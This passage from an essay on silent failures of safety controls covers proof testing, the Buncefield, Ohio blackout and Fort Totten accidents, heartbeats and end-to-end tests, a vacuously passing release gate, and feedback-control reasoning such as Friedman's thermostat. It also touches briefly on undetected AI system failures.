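*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes how engineers at Netflix deliberately cause failures in the service while customers are using it. One program, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. A larger exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. Both test the controls that should move work to other machines or keep the service running with fewer features.

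The engineers begin each experiment by choosing a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of videos customers start each second, and predicting that it will hold steady despite a fault. They then inject the fault. If the measure changes, they have found a weakness under conditions they chose. They prefer to test the live system rather than a copy because a copy never has quite the same traffic or settings.

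The proof-test formula helps explain why they do this so often. Engineers change software constantly, and any change can break a fallback that nobody is using. If changes break the fallback twice a year on average, it would be broken about 57% of the time with a yearly test and about 0.4% of the time with a test every working day. These figures assume the test exercises the right fault. Engineers can inject only the failures they have thought of, so chaos engineering has a coverage problem too.

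Backups are a more familiar example of a control with few demands on it, since most organisations rarely need to restore lost data. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had to do so on January 31, 2017, and described the incident in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). An engineer trying to repair the copying of data between two database servers deleted the data directory on the wrong one. By the time the engineer stopped the command, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

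GitLab's scheduled backups should have been in online storage, but the storage was empty. The backup program was an older version than the database and had been stopping with an error. It should have emailed staff about each error, but the receiving mail server had been rejecting the messages because they lacked the required authentication. Staff had also never switched on disk snapshots for the database servers. They recovered most of the data because an engineer happened to take a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for a test system. GitLab still lost six hours of changes, which affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

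According to the company, nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. Looking at the storage would have been enough to reveal this failure, but a trial restore also reveals corrupt files, missing passwords and a recovery that takes three days when the business can survive only one.

### Buncefield, where a test left the control disabled

The main objection to testing every control is that a test can disable the control and still produce a pass. This happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, before the explosion there on December 11, 2005. *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes how it happened.

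At 18:50 on Saturday, December 10, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, and the reading stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The gauge also drove three alarms, set at successively higher levels. None could sound, because the reading stayed below all three. The supervisors usually relied on the alarms when they filled a tank, so nothing prompted them to intervene.

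The tank had one more control, a high-level switch that did not depend on the gauge. It should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. By 05:37 the tank was over capacity, and petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. A white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers alerted the staff to it, and at 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

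Contractors had installed the switch in July 2004. In normal use, a lid floating on the petrol would rise and lift a weight, which moved a magnet and triggered the alarm. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever so that technicians could test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever moved the magnet as the lid would. Afterwards the technician was supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there.

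The lever could also move down, because the same model could serve as a low-level alarm on other tanks. In a high-level installation like the one at Tank 912, the lower position disabled the switch. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever down, or it could drop under its own weight. TAV had not explained the padlock's purpose to the site operator or the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell seems to have thought that the padlock only prevented tampering, and installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, the lever was therefore either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

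Repeating the test could never have revealed this fault, because the technician began by raising the lever out of the disabled position, and the alarm then sounded as it should. The test itself could also cause the fault. HSE alerted other operators in 2006. Its updated *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warned that such a switch can be inoperative in normal use although "it gives the appearance of functioning normally when tested".

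The formula needs another term for this. If each test has a probability *g* of leaving the control disabled until the next one, the average probability of failure on demand, for an otherwise perfect test, is roughly

*λT*/2 + *g*.

If *λ* = 0.02 per year and one test in a hundred leaves the control inoperable (*g* = 0.01), a control tested yearly has an average unavailability of 0.02 instead of 0.01. With monthly testing the figure is about 0.011, more than ten times what it would be without such errors. At Buncefield *g* was evidently far higher than 0.01, since the Competent Authority describes the switch as "frequently left in an inoperable state".

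Supporters of testing can also cite the same accident. The control-room screen showed a red emergency "stop" button that should have closed the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell never tested the button, although pressing it once would have shown that it didn't work. Independent auditors had also visited the site, but according to the Competent Authority they concentrated on whether systems were in place and did not check whether anyone used them or they were effective.

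Finding the fault in the gauge did not require better testing. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often saw this happen and sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not record the problem in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Buncefield is strong evidence against treating a passed test as proof that a control is ready, but weaker evidence against testing itself, because an untested switch without its padlock could have failed in the same way.

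### Other costs of testing

A control is often out of action during its own test. If each test takes it out of service for a time *τ* while the plant keeps running, the share of time lost is *τ*/*T*, which grows as tests become more frequent. Adding this to *λT*/2 gives a total that is lowest when

*T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*).

For a test that takes eight hours, with *λ* = 0.02, the best interval between tests is about three and a half months. Testing more often than that makes the control less available. Shutting down the plant during the test avoids this problem, but the owner then pays for lost production.

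Tests also wear out equipment. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged power stations to do fewer cold, fast starts of their emergency diesel generators because the tests were damaging the engines. For a control that wears this way, *λ* rises with the number of tests, and the best interval between tests is longer than the one the formula gives.

Technicians sometimes have to close a valve or disconnect an alarm before a test, and may forget to undo it. When the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began in 1979, two closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The presidential commission that investigated could not establish why the valves were closed, but it thought one of the most likely explanations was that nobody had reopened them after a test two days earlier.

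### How engineers reply

The usual answer to weak tests is to test the whole chain at once. *Proof testing*, guidance posted on a forum for instrumentation engineers, recommends end-to-end tests at appropriate intervals, under the conditions expected in a real emergency. At Buncefield, such a test would have meant leaving the lever in its everyday position and raising the floating lid or the petrol until the switch responded. A disabled switch would have failed that test. But raising the petrol means bringing a tank close to overflowing, which is one of the hazards the test lever was meant to avoid. In such cases, the guidance says engineers should explain how else they will reveal failures that would appear only under emergency conditions.

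If a full test would destroy the control, its owner can test a sample. By the rule of three, someone has to fire about 300 powder canisters from a large batch without a failure to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the batch is faulty.

A check after the test costs much less. A second person can confirm that the lever is horizontal, the padlock is on and every valve is back in position. If this catches nine errors in ten, *g* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the yearly figure in the earlier example falls from 0.02 to 0.011. The second person has to know the correct position, which nobody on site at Buncefield did. HSE told operators to obtain the manufacturer's information as well as check the locks. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which is more reliable because a forgotten padlock no longer matters.

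When two controls guard against the same danger, engineers can also stagger the tests. Suppose a tank has two independent switches, either of which can stop the flow, each with *λ* = 0.02 and a yearly test. If technicians test both on the same day, the average chance that both have silently failed is *λ*²*T*²/3, or about 1.3 in 10,000. If they test one in January and the other in July, the chance falls to 5*λ*²*T*²/24, or about 0.8 in 10,000.

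The benefit may be larger for failures with a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts. Staggered tests give someone a chance to find the problem every six months instead of every twelve, provided that whoever finds one dead switch also checks the other. Separate dates also make it less likely that a tired technician will leave both switches disabled. They don't protect against a misunderstanding like the one about the padlock, because a technician would have the same misunderstanding at both tests.

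## The case for controls that report their own failure

A proof test reveals a silent failure only when someone runs the test, which may be months after the control stopped working. Many designers prefer to build the control so that a breakdown interrupts something people need or expect, so people notice the failure at once.

Equifax's inspection device, by contrast, failed open, meaning that the dispute portal kept running without it. If the device had failed closed, by blocking traffic it couldn't read, the portal would have gone down and someone would probably have renewed the certificate that day. But when a device fails closed, every fault in it interrupts the service, so some owners choose to fail open.

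### Making a fault look like danger

For decades, railways have used fail-safe design, in which a broken control goes to its safest state. Signalling engineers divide a line into blocks and need to know which ones contain a train. In a track circuit, a transmitter sends an electrical signal into the rails at one end of a block, and a receiver picks it up at the other. As long as the signal arrives, the receiver's current holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch, to show that the block is empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the system keeps other trains out. A sensor that instead sent a signal when a train arrived would be dangerous, because if it failed, an occupied block would look empty.

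A cut cable or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop. Trains then stop for no reason, and the railway has to send someone to fix the fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) calls the underlying rule the closed-loop principle. A system must verify that every necessary condition is present before it permits anything, and for as long as it does so.

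Emergency shut-off valves in process plants often apply the same idea with a spring. Compressed air holds the valve open against the spring, and an electrically powered solenoid keeps the air in. If the air or power supply fails, the spring closes the valve. A seized valve stays open despite the spring, so these valves still need proof tests.

Designers of fire alarms give the wiring a fault state, separate from normal and alarm, because people would soon stop leaving the building if every broken wire sounded the alarm. In a common arrangement, the control panel sends a small current along the detector wires and through a resistor at the far end. The expected current means the circuit is intact. A detector that senses smoke lets more current flow, and the panel sounds the alarm. If a wire breaks, the current stops, and the panel shows a fault that a technician can investigate without an evacuation.

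### Heartbeats and missing data

In computing, the usual equivalent is a heartbeat. A program might send a short message every minute to a monitor on another machine, and the monitor raises an alarm if three in a row fail to arrive. The monitor needs its own machine because if it shared a server with the program, a server failure would stop both.

GitLab's backup program failed, and its error emails never reached staff. If it had instead sent a message after every successful backup to a monitor that expected one each day, either the backup error or the mail problem would have stopped the messages and raised an alarm.

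Someone still has to decide what the monitor does when data is missing. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when a detector logs more than ten errors in an hour, but a crashed detector sends no error count. If the monitor treats missing data as healthy or keeps the last known state, the display stays green for as long as the detector is down. The crash shows up only if the monitor treats missing data as a fault, or as a separate "no data" state that someone must investigate. Treating missing data as healthy can be reasonable for a program that runs only when a customer places an order, since it has nothing to report when there are no orders. Such a program needs a heartbeat that doesn't depend on customers.

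A heartbeat is in effect a test repeated every minute, so the proof-test arithmetic applies to it. With *λ* = 0.02 per year and a perfect yearly test, the control in the earlier examples had an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01. Now suppose that 90% of its failures stop a heartbeat and that staff repair those within hours. They add almost nothing to the average. The other 10% stay hidden until the yearly test and contribute

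0.1 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.001.

The heartbeat has made the control ten times more dependable. Sending it every second instead of every minute would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that don't stop the heartbeat.

### A release gate that checked almost nothing

A control can also finish on time and report success without examining anything. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that was supposed to block a software release if any of its checks failed. The software looked for particular conditions in stored sensor readings, and each check compared the software's findings with the expected ones.

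On one run, a database that some of the checks needed had not been set up. Those checks ended in errors, and the gate recorded them as unavailable. They included both of the checks for false positives, which should have confirmed that the software raised no alarm when nothing was wrong. Six of the eight consistency checks ran. The gate passed the release and took only 48 seconds, partly because it had skipped so much of the work. The gate stayed green for about two weeks.

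The fault was in the gate's rules for passing a release. One rule counted the violations among checks that had produced a result and passed the release if the count was zero. With no results, the count was zero, so the release passed. Logicians call a statement such as "no check in this set found a violation" vacuously true when the set is empty. Another rule combined the results into one answer and passed the release unless that answer was "false". With no results, it produced a marker for "no answer" instead of "false", so the release passed under this rule too. Both rules looked only at checks that had produced a result, so a check that failed to run could never count against the release.

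A gate like this always passes when none of its checks run. As with the quiet logs at the start, a pass is therefore at best neutral evidence that the checks ran.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which fails the run. The gate now compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It calculates the expected number from the check definitions, because a hard-coded number would become wrong as soon as someone added a check.

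| What happened | Violations counted | Old verdict | Repaired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 checks ran, no violations | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 of 8 ran, one violation | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| 6 of 8 ran, no violations | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine, so the run fails |
| 0 of 2 ran | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine, so the run fails |

The next run failed because only six of the eight consistency checks ran, the same six that had been passing for two weeks. It passed again only after the team closed the gaps and all eight ran. Jeon recommends testing every gate with an input in which nothing runs, because an input in which everything succeeds never exposes this fault. The same comparison of counts can be used for AI classifiers, some of which have turned out not to be running.

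The repaired gate confirmed that the checks had run, but its verdict still didn't depend on whether the software had detected everything it should. That result was only printed on the screen. Separate work later showed that one detection rule was clearing its threshold by 0.000177 percentage points. If the readings had shifted by slightly more than that, the rule would have stopped detecting its condition, but all eight consistency checks would still have run and the gate would still have passed.

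Jeon's account concerns one anonymised system that outsiders can't inspect, and Jeon says the paper's nine cases can't show how common the pattern is, because they came from looking for it. But the reasoning about the empty set doesn't depend on the case, and any programmer can reproduce it in a minute. The mistake is also easy to repeat. Jeon wrote a program to keep identifying details out of the paper's files, and later found that it reported a pass when it had scanned no files.

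### How often AI failures are silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) tried to estimate how often failures of AI systems go unnoticed. Bajaj classified 50 incidents, of which 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, and 14 were synthetic composites. An incident counted as silent if people discovered it only weeks or months later, through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. Of the public incidents, 53% were silent, as were 52% of all 50.

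These figures support the claim that silent failures are common among the AI failures that reach the public record, but they are not a failure rate. Even if the 36 public incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the silent share would run from about 37% to 68%. The sample isn't random, because a fault that an alarm catches within minutes seldom reaches a court, which raises the silent share, and a fault that nobody ever discovers can't appear in the list, which lowers it. Bajaj also treats every failure in the "operational" category as silent by definition, so part of the result comes from the classification.

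Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of silent failure is probably more useful. In many of the incidents, existing data would have revealed the problem, but nobody had installed a monitor to check it. Self-reporting designs are meant for such cases. In one of them, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and no part of the system compared its answers with the airline's policy.

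Other failures leave every available reading normal. In TRL, a widely used library for training language models, a one-line error corrupted the calculation that adjusts the model during training. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, still fell as expected, and a monitor that checked for missing or abnormal training data would not have detected the error. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

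### The alarm software that stalled in Ohio

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, relied on software to alert its control-room operators when a power line failed or a voltage left its normal range. On August 14, 2003, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, and the software then stalled. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), an alarm system can be set up to warn operators of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's wasn't. The operators continued to assume that nothing was wrong because they saw no alarms.

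Two processes had written to the same data at the same moment and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the software's maker, GE Energy, needed about eight weeks to find the error, which could occur only within a window of milliseconds. A GE manager said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. By the rule of three, that record limits the failure rate to about one per million hours. If each of the more than 100 utilities using the software ran one copy around the clock, a failure rate at that limit would still mean nearly one such failure a year among them.

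At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. A few minutes after 16:00 the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and an estimated 50 million people lost power.

A warning within five minutes of the stall would have given the operators about three quarters of an hour before the 15:05 failure. But FirstEnergy already had automatic warnings for its servers, which paged the computer staff when the main server failed at 14:41 and when the backup failed at 14:54. The backup failed because it had taken over the stalled alarm program. The staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, including the alarm program,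 which was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and only learned that they weren't when an operator told them at 15:42.

Whether a heartbeat would have helped therefore depends on where it came from. A heartbeat from the main server would have continued until 14:41, almost half an hour after the stall. One that reported only whether the alarm program was running could have continued through most of the afternoon, because a program in an endless loop is still running. A heartbeat that the program sent only after processing an alarm would have stopped at 14:14. Jeon similarly separates the question "What is this check unable to see?" from whether the check is running.

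The control room also had paper charts that recorded conditions on the grid. While both servers were down, the paper kept moving and the pens drew straight lines at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. The stuck gauge at Buncefield misled supervisors in the same way. A monitor can catch this fault by checking the time of the latest reading as well as its value.

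A self-reporting control is also of little use if its report goes to the wrong people. The computer staff received both pages but did not tell the operators, who were relying on the alarms. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American Electric Reliability Council, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause of the blackout. It attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by the people and organisations involved.

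### The track circuit that missed a train

At Fort Totten, in Washington, D.C., a failed control kept signaling "safe". On June 17, 2009, technicians replaced part of a track circuit near the station and had to raise the transmitter's power to get it working. At the new setting, the electronics generated a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. The stray signal was similar enough to the real one to keep the relay energized even when a train diverted the real signal, so that section of track still appeared empty.

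The circuit missed almost every train for the next five days. Each train stopped receiving speed commands when it entered the block. The system treated this loss as an order to stop, but the train's momentum usually carried it into the next block, where detection worked. Brief losses of speed commands were common, and the investigators found no record that any driver had reported one there. On the afternoon of June 22, a train entered slowly behind another one and stopped with its whole length inside the 738-foot block. The system then sent the train behind it a command to travel at 55 miles an hour, and the resulting collision killed nine people.

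The railway's fail-safe design protected against a lost signal, but this fault created a false signal. The NTSB notes that the fail-safe approach requires designers to foresee every way the system could fail catastrophically. A 1980 safety analysis for the Washington system did not consider failures inside the track circuits.

A second control, the central computer, compared neighbouring blocks and would have raised an alarm each time this circuit appeared to miss a train. But it produced about 3,000 alarms of that kind a week, plus about 5,000 for empty blocks that registered as occupied, which together come to one every 76 seconds. The transit authority had classed them all as minor, so the computer deleted any that a controller hadn't acknowledged within a minute. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits accounted for most of the alarms. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not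 have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

A serious objection to relying on self-reporting is that people stop noticing the alarms if nobody repairs the faults that cause them. Many faults in a fail-safe circuit make it falsely indicate a train. Repairing the worst 100 circuits would have made the remaining alarms much easier to notice.

The technicians had also tested the faulty circuit. In their usual test, they imitated a train's wheels by laying a metal bridge across the rails near the transmitter, and the circuit detected it. When investigators repeated the test after the accident, the circuit detected the bridge near the transmitter, missed it in the middle, and detected it only intermittently at the other end. The authority's engineers had found the same weakness after two near-collisions in 2005 and issued instructions to test the middle as well. None of the technicians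 the NTSB interviewed knew of those instructions.

### Sending a test signal through the whole path

Engineers handle these cases by testing the control's entire job automatically and often. Jeon traces the idea to a 1984 paper on computer networks by Saltzer, Reed and Clark. They argued that a program needs an answer from the far end, "'I did it', or 'I didn't'", and not just confirmation that its message reached another computer.

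At FirstEnergy, a computer could have added a harmless fault report, marked as a test, to the incoming data every five minutes. A separate computer would have checked that its alarm appeared on the operators' screens. The check would have failed by 14:20 and again after the 15:08 restart, whatever the diagnostics showed. The operators themselves would have needed to receive the result.

A railway can use its own trains to test its track circuits, because each train has to pass through every block in order. After the near-collisions in 2005, the Washington engineers wrote a program that searched recorded data for missed trains. It flagged any circuit that changed to "empty" less than three seconds after the next one changed to "occupied", since even a four-car train can't leave a block that quickly. They recommended running it once a month on three hours of busy traffic. Managers later said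 staff had done so, but nobody could produce records. Since the accident, engineers have run a modified version twice a day on the previous 24 hours of data.

The Fort Totten circuit failed to detect the first passenger train after the repair on June 17. A check after every train would have revealed the fault that morning, and even the twice-daily check would probably have caught it within a day, well before the collision. Both checks can reveal a fault only after the circuit has missed a real train, so they rely on that train not stopping in the block with another behind it. The NTSB had recommended analysing the data in real time to shorten the delay.

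A test signal has to imitate a demand, and the track circuit's own signal does not. It runs continuously, but it tests only whether the circuit can report an empty block. Changing the signal's code regularly, so that the receiver could reject anything out of date, would probably not have helped at Fort Totten, because the stray signal came from the same transmitter and followed its code. Finding the fault required bridging the rails in the middle of the block while checking whether the relay dropped.

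Tests through the whole path take more work to run than heartbeats. Operators have to be able to tell test alarms from real ones, and a filter that hides test alarms can hide real ones by mistake. The test also covers only demands that resemble it. In the earlier example, if a whole-path test revealed 99% of failures instead of the heartbeat's 90%, the average probability of failure on demand would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. The remaining probability would come from failures that neither method could detect, and the owner would still need the yearly proof test to find them.

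The monitor that checks the test signal can also fail silently. Two monitors on separate machines can check each other, but a fault in their shared network could stop both from reporting. So some organisations also have the monitor send someone a message every morning listing which controls passed. This works only if that person notices a missing message the same day.

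## The case for measuring what a control absorbs

Proof tests and heartbeats are evidence that a control could act if needed, but poor evidence of how much it has been doing. People who study feedback look at the disturbances acting on a system and the effort the control makes against them. They distrust a steady outcome because it can mean either that the control is working well or that nothing has disturbed the system.

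### Friedman's thermostat

Suppose a furnace keeps a room at 20°C all winter. Its records would show that it burns more fuel on colder days, but that the indoor temperature isn't correlated with either fuel use or the outdoor temperature. Someone who had only those records might conclude that furnaces don't heat rooms. Brulé (2017), in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, calls this example "Friedman's thermostat", after the economist Milton Friedman, and credits another economist, Nick Rowe, with popularising the general lesson.

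Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in a room with a reasonably good one. By then the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was offsetting changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. While velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, the Fed held money growth down to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell again, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. A statistician who compared only money growth with inflation would see money growth more than double while inflation hardly moved, and might conclude that money has no effect on prices.

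Rowe's version, which The American Prospect quotes at length, is about a car on a hilly road. A skilled driver presses the pedal uphill and eases off downhill, so the speed stays constant, and a passenger who knows nothing about cars concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. A regression of speed on both can't separate their effects, because the pedal and the slope always change together. If a clumsy driver presses slightly too little on every hill, the pedal will appear to slow the car down.

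However, the passenger in the parable would see the same steady speed if pedals and hills had no effect and the driver was pressing the pedal out of superstition. To rule that out, the passenger has to know how engines work or try an experiment, such as asking the driver to hold the pedal still on a hill. Similarly, a company might hire more guards whenever burglaries increase nearby, and never be burgled, even if the guards deter no one. The guards' hours record how the company responded to the danger, but someone still has to establish that the response worked.

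### A controller in two equations

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated about the simplest controller possible. *P* is the quantity to be controlled, *R* its target, *O* the controller's output and *D* the disturbance. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error:

d*O*/d*t* = *k*(*R* − *P*).

The output and the disturbance add up to the controlled quantity:

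*P* = *O* + *D*.

The controller senses *P* but not the disturbance *D*. Suppose the target is 0 and *D* jumps from 0 to 1. *P* jumps to 1, the output *O* starts to fall, and *P* shrinks as exp(−*kt*). With *k* = 100 per second, Kennaway's value, *P* falls to 0.37 after a hundredth of a second and below 0.01 after a twentieth. *O* goes to −1 and stays there for as long as the disturbance lasts. Someone who looks a second later will find nothing unusual in *P*, but can read the size of the disturbance from *O*.

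Kennaway then let the disturbance vary smoothly and at random for 1,000 simulated seconds. It varied about 23 times as much as the remaining error. The correlations were as follows.

| Pair | Does one directly affect the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output *O* and controlled quantity *P* | Yes, each affects the other | 0.002 |
| Disturbance *D* and controlled quantity *P* | Yes | 0.043 |
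| Output *O* and disturbance *D* | No, only through *P* | −0.999 |

In runs of this length, a correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation is therefore close to zero for both directly linked pairs, but almost perfect for the pair with no direct link.

This follows from the equations. When *R* = 0, the first one gives *P* = −(1/*k*)·d*O*/d*t*. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes each level about as often rising as falling. So *O* and *P* are uncorrelated. A fast controller also keeps *O* close to −*D*, which leaves *P* close to (1/*k*)·d*D*/d*t*, so the same argument applies to *D* and *P*. *P* is the small part of the disturbance that the controller has not yet cancelled. A larger *k* makes that part smaller, so a better controller leaves less evidence of its work in the outcome.

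Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, prove a related result for a broad class of controllers that, like Kennaway's, accumulate the error over time. In the long run, the measured value of the controlled quantity equals its target and contains no information about the disturbance. The effort does contain it. In their simplest example, a quantity *x* obeys

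d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *bu* + *d*,

where *u* is the control's effort and *d* the disturbance. Once the controller is holding *x* at its target *r*, the effort settles at *u* = (*ar* − *d*)/*b*. Anyone who knows *a*, *b* and *r* can solve this for *d*. In the same way, a winter's fuel bill is a fair measure of how cold it was outside, while the living-room thermometer is no use for that.

If the controller stops working, its output stays constant and the controlled quantity varies with the disturbance. The table compares this case with other states of the system.

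| State of the system | Disturbance | Control's output | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control working | Varies | Mirrors the disturbance | Steady |
| Control dead | Varies | Constant | Follows the disturbance |
| Sensor stuck at the target value | Varies | Constant | Steady, but false |
| Nothing to oppose, control working or dead | Constant | Constant | Steady |

Someone who watches only the measured outcome can identify a failed control only if a disturbance occurs. A working control, a stuck sensor and an undisturbed system all produce the same steady line. The supervisors at Buncefield saw such a line when their gauge stuck. A steady line is weak evidence that a control works unless the control's output mirrors a disturbance that someone has measured separately.

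The control's effort can also give a warning before the outcome changes. Suppose a pump keeps a basement dry by running for 20 minutes in every hour, and a year later it needs 50. The basement is still dry, but the pump has little capacity left. Once it runs for the full 60 minutes, any more water will stay on the floor. Rowe makes a similar point about a driver whose car slows down on a very steep hill even with the pedal to the floor. The hill's effect becomes visible only when the driver has no more power to use. The pump could be running longer because more water is coming in or because it is worn, so the owner would also need a rain gauge to help tell which.

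### When nobody can measure the disturbances

One objection is that disturbances are often too numerous or obscure to measure. Kennaway tested the effect of incomplete measurement by splitting the disturbance into a measured part, with 90% of the variation, and an unmeasured part with the rest. Adding complete measurements to the output would have reproduced the outcome, *P*, exactly. With 10% of the variation unmeasured, the sum had a correlation with *P* of only 0.132, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation left in *P*. When control is good, an incomplete list of disturbances therefore can't be used to reconstruct the outcome.

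The output was still an accurate record of the disturbance. Its correlation was −0.947 with the measured part and −0.999 with the whole. The controller opposed both measured and unmeasured influences because it sensed only their combined effect on *P*. So if somebody records a control's output, unmeasured disturbances are less of a problem than they first appear.

The objection is much stronger when nobody records the output. The relief valve had no counter, so its years without an accident were only weak evidence that it worked.

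A faulty or misplaced sensor can also make the output misleading. Kennaway gives the example of a candle near a thermostat. The thermostat senses the candle's warmth, the furnace burns less, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone reading the fuel records would conclude that the weather had turned mild. Even a rough outdoor thermometer would reveal the mistake, so it is worth measuring part of the disturbance when most of it can't be measured.

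### Disturbing the system on purpose

An investigator can apply a disturbance instead of waiting for one. Kennaway describes a way to do this, the test for the controlled variable, which comes from William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology. The investigator applies a disturbance that should change some quantity through a mechanism they understand, then checks whether the quantity moves much less than expected. If so, they look for something else that moved to oppose the disturbance.

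To test a heating system, for example, someone could open a window on a cold day. If the thermometer still reads 20°C and the furnace burns more fuel, the system is probably controlling the temperature. If the reading stays the same but the furnace does nothing, the thermometer may be broken.

The opposing movement matters because some things stay put without any control, such as a board nailed in place. A ball in a bowl resists a push, but it moves in proportion to the push and stays displaced until the push ends, whereas Kennaway's controller brings the quantity all the way back while the push continues.

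The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the control to handle. When Kennaway made the disturbances vary ten times faster than the controller could respond, the pattern of correlations changed completely, and an investigator could have concluded that there was no controller. Passing the test also proves little about larger disturbances, since a furnace that can make up for an open window in October may still be too weak to heat the house on a January night.

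This procedure keeps the control in its normal working state, so it carries less risk than a proof test does of someone leaving a lever in the wrong position, as technicians did at Buncefield. Unlike most fault injection, it adds to the load and leaves every component working.

A small deliberate disturbance can also measure a control's effect when ordinary records give the wrong answer. Desai and colleagues simulated two variables that influence each other in a loop. The true effect of the first on the second was +1, but a regression on ordinary operating data gave −0.125, which has the wrong sign. They then injected a random signal into the loop and used only the variation it caused, which gave an estimate of 0.990. More ordinary data would not have fixed the regression, because the feedback caused the error.

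### Problems that never happened

The organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". People in a well-run control room make small corrections all day, and as a result nothing happens. Observers see a constant outcome and don't think it needs explaining.

Measuring what a control absorbs affects who gets rewarded. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on a decade of work and more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Its title quotes an engineer at a car company. Most of the companies rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute over people who prevented the trouble. The rescuers were promoted, and as senior managers they were likely to favour others like themselves.

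Repenning and Sterman also describe a "grace period" after supervisors skip maintenance. Output rises because the machines no longer stop for scheduled work, and maintenance costs fall. The breakdowns come later, perhaps under a different supervisor. Until then, anyone who judges supervisors by outcomes will prefer one who lets the machines wear out to one who maintains them.

Successful prevention makes itself look unnecessary, which people often call the prevention paradox. (Epidemiologists also use the name for a measure that helps a population a great deal but each person in it very little.) The best-known case is the repair of computers for the year 2000. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the usual estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on January 1. Critics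 said the money had been wasted and pointed to countries such as Italy that had spent far less and also had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had made for everyone.

Comparing countries can't settle this, because the countries that spent less on repairs differed from the others in many ways. The repair teams' records are better evidence. The teams set the clocks forward on test machines and listed the programs that failed, and each listed failure is a problem that somebody found and removed in time. Running repaired and unrepaired copies of a program side by side, set to the same date, would show directly what the repair achieved.

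Some faults did get through. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody found the error until May. The date faults were real, and some could do serious harm, but it is harder to know whether repairing every minor program in advance was cheaper than waiting for some to break. To find out, organisations would have had to leave a random selection of minor programs unrepaired, which few managers in 1999 would have agreed to do.

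Counting the problems that people absorb would give preventers some of the credit they deserve, but it can also reward the wrong people. An engineer who writes careless code and fixes 50 faults before release has absorbed more than a colleague whose code had only five faults to fix. Repenning and Sterman's main advice is to remove the causes of defects, which leaves fewer to fix. A manager who pays only for fixes will end up paying the firefighters again. The count is much more useful for judging whether a control works than for judging who did the most good.

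### Near misses and precursors

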